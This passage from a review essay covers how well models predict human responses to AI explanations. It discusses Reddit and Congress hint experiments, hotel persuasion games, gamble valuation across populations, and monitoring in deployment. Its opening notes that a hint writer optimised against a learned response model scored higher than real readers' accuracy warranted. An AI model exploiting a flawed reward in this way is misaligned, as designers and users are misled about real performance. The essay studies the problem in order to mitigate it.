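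In the clearest cases of over-optimisation, real performance falls while the predicted score keeps rising. People's accuracy rose overall in this study, but it could have peaked partway through training and then declined. The researchers tested only the final version, so it would be worth testing a few earlier versions on people.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work in which cautious adjustments to the reward, or combinations of several reward models, limited this problem. The response model already averages the predictions of five networks. A more cautious version could use the lowest of the five, so that a hint would score high only if all five predictions were high.

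Another option is to update the response model as the hints change. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of its method that retrains the reward model on new outputs mixed with 10% of the older data. Doing the same for hints would require new human decisions each round. The 3,779 decisions that people made with the best hints would be good data for the first round, but any improved hints would then need a new test.

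### The same method with political speeches

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They fitted a new response model to 11,615 decisions by 2,413 people and trained a new hint writer. In the final test, 480 people made 4,787 decisions about 300 new speeches.

Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from untrained Qwen given examples, and 61.7% with hints from the trained model. This 11-point gain on a second task makes it unlikely that the first result depended on some peculiarity of Reddit posts or GPT-5.4's writing. The researchers didn't repeat the comparisons with training on preferences or synthetic decisions, so the evidence that human decisions are the best training data still comes from one task. They also didn't report predicted accuracy for the new hints,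 so it's unclear whether the response model's predictions were again too high.

### Training without a model of people

In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to help people without predicting their responses. The reward came from an ideal decision-maker like the one used for screening explanations, and some of the same researchers worked on both projects. The reward measured how much a set of signals improved the ideal decision-maker's choices when added to an existing recommendation, and it gave no credit for signals that the text didn't support.

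In a preregistered test, 232 people judged whether the last response in a conversation between a person and a language model was toxic. They always saw the judgement of one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. The trained model added signals such as "promotes violence", with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

People were right 60.9% of the time with these signals, 49.8% without them and 48.2% with only a second AI's verdict. The 11-point gain from the signals is close to the gains from training on human decisions, so a model of human responses isn't always necessary. The verdict alone didn't help, which suggests that a label might not have worked as well as the trained hints for spotting AI texts.

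These results are hard to generalise. Everyone saw the annotators' judgement, which was correct 84.7% of the time across the full test data, so people who copied it on typical conversations would have done much better than 60.9%. Either the 28 conversations in the experiment were unusual or people largely ignored the annotation.

Everyone in this experiment saw all four kinds of help, on different conversations, so the researchers could estimate how much the effect varied between people. The signals raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.45 on average, with a standard deviation between people of 0.46. If the individual effects follow a normal distribution, about one person in six did worse with the signals than without them. That share could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, based on the 95% interval for the standard deviation. Shu and colleagues couldn't measure this variation directly because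 each of their participants saw only one kind of hint.

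## Applying a predictor to new people, tasks and explanations

Designers usually want to use a response model on people, cases or explanations that weren't in its data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later applied to. A model can predict well under one kind of shift and poorly under another. For example, a model fitted to online workers' decisions may predict their decisions about new patients well but predict surgeons' decisions poorly.

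The table below shows which kinds of shift the main studies tested. A source is the person, method or language model that produces the explanations. Some of the most informative tests come from games in which one player tries to persuade another to book a hotel. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) used human persuaders, and *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) used simple programs. Andrews and colleagues studied how much people think gambles are worth.

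| Test | New cases | New explanations, same source | New source | New people | New population | New task | Later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, diabetes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, saliency maps | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, CoAX | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shu and colleagues, first hints | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
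| Shu and colleagues, trained hints | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Apel and colleagues, hotels | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not stated |
| Shapira and colleagues, hotels | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Andrews and colleagues, gambles | Partly | – | – | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |

The diabetes test is marked "partly" because each person was tested on patients who were new to them, but other people in the data may have judged the same patients. Shu and colleagues' volunteers were anonymous, so some may have contributed to both the fitting data and the test.

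None of the tests with AI explanations covers a new population or a new task. The experiment with political speeches doesn't fill this gap, because Shu and colleagues fitted a new response model for it.

### Explanations from a new source

The source of an explanation can change decisions even when it doesn't change accuracy. In the first stage of the AI-text experiment, Shu and colleagues used hints from three language models. People who saw GPT's hints answered "human" for 66% of the human texts and 63% of the AI texts, compared with 56% and 53% for people who saw Gemini's hints. Both groups were right about half the time, but those who saw GPT's hints answered "human" about 10 percentage points more often. A response model fitted only to Gemini's hints could easily miss this difference.

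Shu and colleagues could use their existing data to measure the problem, by fitting the response model to hints from two of the language models and testing it on hints from the third. Their later test used hints from new sources, but one source was a hint writer trained to score well under the response model, and the response model overestimated readers' accuracy with that writer's hints by 7.5 points. The effects of explanations not optimised against the model may be easier to predict.

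The hotel games test new sources more thoroughly. In each of ten rounds, the persuader sees seven real Booking.com reviews of a hotel and their scores, then sends the text of one review to the other player, who sees no scores and decides whether to book. The persuader gains from every booking, while the other player gains from booking only if the hotel is good enough.

Apel and colleagues fitted their models to 408 pairs of players and tested them on 101 new pairs, who played with ten new hotels. Given the reviews and the player's choices so far, their most accurate model predicted 76.9% of the remaining choices correctly, compared with 73.3% for always predicting a booking. The models also predicted the share of remaining hotels that a player would book, but none had a smaller typical error than the 24.6 points from predicting the average share for everyone.

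The models' scores depended heavily on how they represented the reviews. The 76.9% came from features the researchers defined by hand, such as whether the positive part of a review is shorter than the negative part. With features from BERT, an early language model, the same kind of model scored 62.6%, well below the simple rule. The training data had only ten hotels with seven reviews each, so a model with detailed text features could probably memorise how people had responded to particular reviews. A model trained on thousands of decisions about only a few dozen explanations could have the same problem.

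### What simulated players added

Shapira and colleagues put the game in a phone app, with bots as the persuaders. A greedy bot always sent the best review. An honest one sent the best review for a good hotel and the worst for a bad one. A third sent the best review if the player had just booked, and an average one otherwise. The researchers fitted their models to 71,579 decisions by 210 people who played against six bots. They then predicted 15,625 decisions by 35 other people, who played later against six different bots. The hotels were the same, so this tested the models on new people and persuaders but not on new reviews.

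A neural network fitted to the human decisions was right 82.6% of the time. Adding games between bots and simulated players raised its accuracy to 83.6%. Simulated games alone gave only 78.6%.

The simulated players mixed three rules: trust the bot if its recent reviews matched the hotels' quality, judge the current review by its text, or choose at random. To represent learning, they also had a growing chance of simply making the right choice. At the learning rate the researchers selected, this chance reaches only about 4% after ten rounds, but without it, the players' games neither improved nor harmed the predictions.

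Simulated games improved accuracy most on hard cases. To identify these, the researchers trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting points and called a case hard if the copies didn't all make the same prediction. Simulated games raised accuracy on these cases from 53.7% to 60.8%.

I would not expect every new source to be this easy.

The test bots came from a family of 1,179 strategies, and the simulated players met bots drawn from that whole family, so the simulation covered the kinds of behaviour in the test. A designer who switches to a new language model has no comparable list of what the model might write. The one-point gain was also measured on only 35 test players, and the published intervals reflect differences between copies of the network, not between people.

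Simulated players that learned gradually and relied only on the review text behaved more like people than the full mixture of players did, but the full mixture made better training data. The researchers suggest that the mixture's random choices made the network more robust.

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, had language models play the game instead of people. With enough of these players, a predictor trained only on their choices was more accurate than one trained on human choices. But its probabilities were much less well calibrated, and training on a mixture of both kinds of data gave the best results. They didn't test bots missing from the training data.

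Poor calibration matters more for predicting a change than for predicting a decision. Suppose 55% of people book after reading one review and 70% book after reading a different one, but a predictor gives 65% and 95%. Both predictions are correctly above 50%, so the poor calibration doesn't reduce the predictor's accuracy on decisions. But it predicts a difference of 30 points when the real difference is 15.

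All the scores from these games are for predictions of final decisions. Every version of the game includes a review, so researchers can't use it to measure how much seeing a review changes the decision compared with seeing none. They could still compare the predicted and observed booking rates for different reviews of the same hotel, since different bots often send different reviews.

### Adjusting a model to one person

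When a new user has made only a few decisions, a model of the average person ignores what is particular to that user, and a model fitted to the user alone is mostly noise. Partial pooling combines the two. Suppose that people switch to the AI's answer 40% of the time when it disagrees with them, and that individual rates vary around this average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A standard estimate of one person's rate is

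$$\hat p = \frac{k\,p + n\,\bar y}{k + n}, \qquad k = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2} - 1$$

where $p$ is the average rate, $s$ the standard deviation between people, $n$ the number of decisions seen from this person and $\bar y$ the share in which they switched. Here $k$ is about 10, so the average counts as much as ten of the person's own decisions.

| Switches seen | Person's own rate | Estimate with partial pooling |
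|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 53% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 67% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 76% |

An individual's explanation effect takes far longer to learn, because it is a difference between two rates. Suppose the effects average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. This is realistic, since the effects in Guo and colleagues' experiment on toxic conversations varied by about 11 points. The weight on a person's own data is

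$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where SE is the standard error of the effect measured for that person. With ten decisions seen with the explanation and ten without, the standard error is about 22 points and the weight is one sixth. If the person's measured effect is 40 points, the estimate rises only from 10 to 15. The person's own data would get half the weight only after about 100 decisions.

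In their diabetes framework, Li and colleagues pooled the rules people used without the AI's help, but not the effects of that help. Pooling those effects too would be a natural improvement.

Adding a person's history doesn't always improve predictions. In the game with human persuaders, one model scored 78.8% with the reviews alone and 76.9% when it also had the player's earlier choices. Results for other models were mixed. But in the study with language-model players, Shapira and colleagues found that the history of the interaction was important for predicting human choices. The results may differ because earlier rounds only help if a model has enough data to learn how to interpret them.

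For someone the system has no data on, the best single prediction is the average effect among similar people, which is 10 points with the figures above. If individual effects are normally distributed, 95% of people have an effect between about −10 and 30 points, and about one person in six has a negative effect. Data from more participants would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

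Designers sometimes describe a stranger to a language model and ask it to respond as that person would. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared such descriptions with instructions derived from equations for how people weigh evidence. On historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, models given the equation-based instructions matched real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often, at least when the models were stronger ones. This result is about final verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the equations would predict how much an argument changes a verdict.

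### New populations and new tasks

Andrews and colleagues provide the most careful test of transfer between populations. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Each participant had stated how much money they considered as good as a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $10. The researchers fitted each model to one group, then used it to predict the answers of another.

Within 38 of the 44 groups, the flexible algorithms predicted slightly better than the economic models. The best economic model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its error was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

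The ranking reversed when the models were applied to new groups. The researchers divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to that group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes predicted a new group almost as well as the best model fitted to it, but the random forest did much worse when it transferred badly.

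An example from the paper shows why. Suppose we know only that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted to this predicts $3 for every gamble. An economic model can use the same data to estimate how people value money, and then predict just under $11 for a gamble with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. If people value this gamble at $11, the economic model is nearly right and the tree is off by $8.

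The algorithms did worst when the training gambles were too alike. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these groups, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. For explanations, this suggests that a designer who expects to use a model elsewhere should collect responses to varied explanations, even if some would never appear in the finished system.

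The economic models lost this advantage in data from 30 countries, where participants judged nearly the same gambles. A theory helps a model extend what it has learned to a new gamble, but finding out whether people in another country value the same gamble differently requires asking them.

The same should hold when a designer moves from online workers to experts. Li and colleagues point out that their data came from laypeople judging patients on only six features. An explanation's effect on accuracy could reverse even if experts responded to it exactly as laypeople do. Suppose an explanation makes people 20 points more likely to switch when the AI disagrees with them, whether or not the AI is right, and the AI is right 75% of the time. By the earlier formula $\delta(q-p)$, accuracy rises by 3 points among laypeople who are right 60% of the time alone, and falls by 2 points among experts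 who are right 85% of the time alone. A designer can easily measure the experts' unaided accuracy and correct for that difference, but learning how readily experts switch requires separate data from experts.

Andrews and colleagues also show how much data it takes to promise anything about a new setting. Suppose a designer has data from $n$ settings, fits the model to each one in turn and tests it on all the others. If the new setting is drawn from the same population of settings, the chance that its error is no larger than the worst one seen is at least

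$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four tasks, the most used in any explanation study described here, this guarantees only 60%. A 90% guarantee takes 19 tasks. The assumption is also generous, since designers often apply a model to a task precisely because it is unlike the ones they have studied.

It isn't clear how far the advantage of economic models extends beyond gambles. Liang cites a 2019 finding that, in new contexts, structured economic models gave better policy recommendations on cash payments to families than flexible algorithms did, but says researchers need more evidence on how broadly this holds. Neither result is about how people respond to explanations.

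### General models of human choice

Researchers can also train one language model on the results of many psychology experiments, in the hope that it learns patterns that apply to new ones. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and others published in 2025. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* that Centaur predicts behaviour better than psychological models designed for particular tasks. They also argue, citing a paper by Frank and Goodman, that matching people's behaviour does not explain it. This is also a practical problem for a designer, because it is hard to tell where a model's predictions will fail if it gives no reasons for them.

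Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller language model with Centaur's method, which scores the model only on the parts of the text that record human responses. They used 13,102 choices between gambles for training and 1,462 for testing. The model's predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Ordinary training on the whole text did about equally well, as did a version that wrote out its reasoning before each prediction. A specialised neural network from an earlier study, which received the gambles as numbers instead of text, was off by about 11 points.

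This tested the training method on new problems of a familiar kind, not Centaur itself on a new task, and it involved no AI advice or explanations. Good predictions of choices between gambles don't show that a model can predict how an explanation will change a decision. Before relying on a general model, a designer should give it the same case with two different explanations and compare the predicted difference with the difference observed in people's decisions.

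### People change with practice

A response model fitted to people's first decisions may not describe their hundredth, because they may learn the task, get tired or change how much they trust the AI. Shapira and colleagues found that players made more correct choices as they approached the game in which they beat a bot. Part of this rise comes from how it was measured, because a player beats a bot by reaching a target score that they missed in every earlier game. The finding that simulated players were useful only if they learned is better evidence that learning matters.

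In the AI-text experiment, by contrast, practice made almost no difference. People saw the right answer after every decision, but the log-odds of a correct answer rose by only 0.002 per decision (95% interval −0.001 to 0.004). Over 20 decisions, that would raise accuracy by about 1 percentage point, or 2 at the upper end of the interval. Shu and colleagues estimated a single trend for all their groups, so the trend doesn't show whether the hints became more or less effective. Adding an interaction between the hints and the number of earlier decisions would test that.

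The cases can change as well. A hint that points to typical signs of AI writing is only useful while AI models write that way. If their writing changes, the response model may still correctly predict that readers will answer "AI" when they see the hint, but that answer will be wrong more often.

### Predictions that change behaviour

A system that acts on its predictions can also change how people respond to explanations, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. Suppose people pay less attention to an explanation as it becomes familiar, so that showing it in a share $s$ of cases raises accuracy in those cases by $20 - 15s$ percentage points. The gain is then close to 20 points if the system rarely shows the explanation, but only 5 points if it always does.

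A designer who tests the explanation on a few cases will measure an effect of nearly 20 points and decide to show it every time. The effect then drops to 5 points. If the designer refits the response model to the new data, it will predict this correctly, but the system will still show the explanation on every case because 5 points is better than no effect. Showing it on two thirds of cases would give an effect of 10 points on each, or 6.7 points averaged over all cases. The designer can't find this better policy by refitting, because everyone in the new data has seen the explanation equally often. To find it, the designer would have to vary how often different groups of users see the explanation.

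The hotel games offer some evidence that people respond to a persuader's policy as well as to the message. Shapira and colleagues found that a player's response depends on the current review and the history with that persuader, so a favourable review can have less influence after earlier ones proved misleading. When they let language-model players see only the last one or two rounds, the data from those players were noticeably worse for predicting people. If a company starts choosing its most persuasive explanations, users' responses will therefore probably change, even if each explanation would have worked well on its own.

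### Checking a predictor in use

Rising log loss on recent decisions is a clear warning, but the effect of an explanation could disappear entirely without visibly changing it. In the earlier example with 100 patients, a model that ignored a 40-point effect had almost the same log loss as a perfect one.

A more reliable check is to keep randomising on a small scale. Suppose a system supports 1,000 decisions a week and omits the explanation from a random 5% of them. After about eight weeks, the designer will have about 400 decisions made without the explanation and can estimate the explanation's average effect to within about 5 percentage points. If the model predicted an effect of 10 points and the measured effect is 3, the interval runs from −2 to 8, so the prediction was too high. The margin is wider if the same people make many of the decisions.

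Because of carryover between decisions, randomising by decision measures only the immediate effect. To find out how explanations affect people over several months, the designer needs to assign some users to work without explanations for the whole period. In medicine or lending, this may be acceptable only if working without explanations is already normal. Otherwise, the designer can compare two explanations that both seem safe.

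Some signs that a predictor will transfer poorly are visible before anyone responds. Andrews and colleagues used only facts about the gambles, such as the range of prizes, to predict how much worse the random forest would transfer than prospect theory. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than a constant guess. A designer can check whether new cases and explanations resemble those in the fitting data. An explanation three times as long as any in the data, or one that argues against the AI when all the others supported it, should prompt a new test.

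### When to withhold a prediction

Disagreement between copies of a model is a useful reason to withhold a prediction. In the hotel game with bots, the network was right on 53.7% of hard cases, which made up about 15% of the test. It must have been right on about 88% of the rest. A designer who ignored the predictions for hard cases would lose little, because they were barely better than chance. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake about a new source.

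To predict an explanation's effect, the designer should compare how much each copy predicts the explanation will change the decision, not which decision each copy predicts. All the copies might predict that most people will say yes with or without an explanation, but differ on whether the explanation makes a yes more likely.

A system that withholds a prediction still has to show something. Suppose the model predicts that a new explanation will raise accuracy by 6 points, and its errors on similar new sources have had a standard deviation of 8 points. If the errors are normal and the prediction is unbiased, there is a 23% chance that the explanation will lower accuracy. Showing it is still the better choice if gains and losses matter equally. If the explanation could lead a doctor to miss a serious illness, the designer should keep the tested alternative and try the new explanation in a supervised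 experiment first.
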